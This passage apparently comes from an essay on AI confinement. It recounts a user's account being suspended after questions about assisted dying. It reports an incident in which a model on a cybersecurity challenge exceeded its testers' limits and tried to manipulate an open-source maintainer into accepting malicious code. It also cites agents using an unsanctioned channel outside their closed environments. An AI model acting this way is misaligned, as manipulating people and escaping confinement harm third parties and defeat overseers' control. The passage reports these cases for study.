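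Another commenter described an apparent case of outside monitoring, which the diary lacks. The commenter had asked Anthropic's Claude detailed questions about assisted dying for research, and lost access to the account a couple of days later, until an appeal restored it. The company may have misjudged the user, but it could see that something might be wrong.

None of these users was a gatekeeper, since the chatbots were already available to the public. The AI Security Institute describes an incident from the summer of 2026 that is closer to the AI-box problem. A model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what its testers had allowed and tried to manipulate the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. Confinement can also fail without persuasion. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports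 that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found about 1,200 OpenAI agents using an unsanctioned channel, even though each was supposed to be working in its own closed environment.
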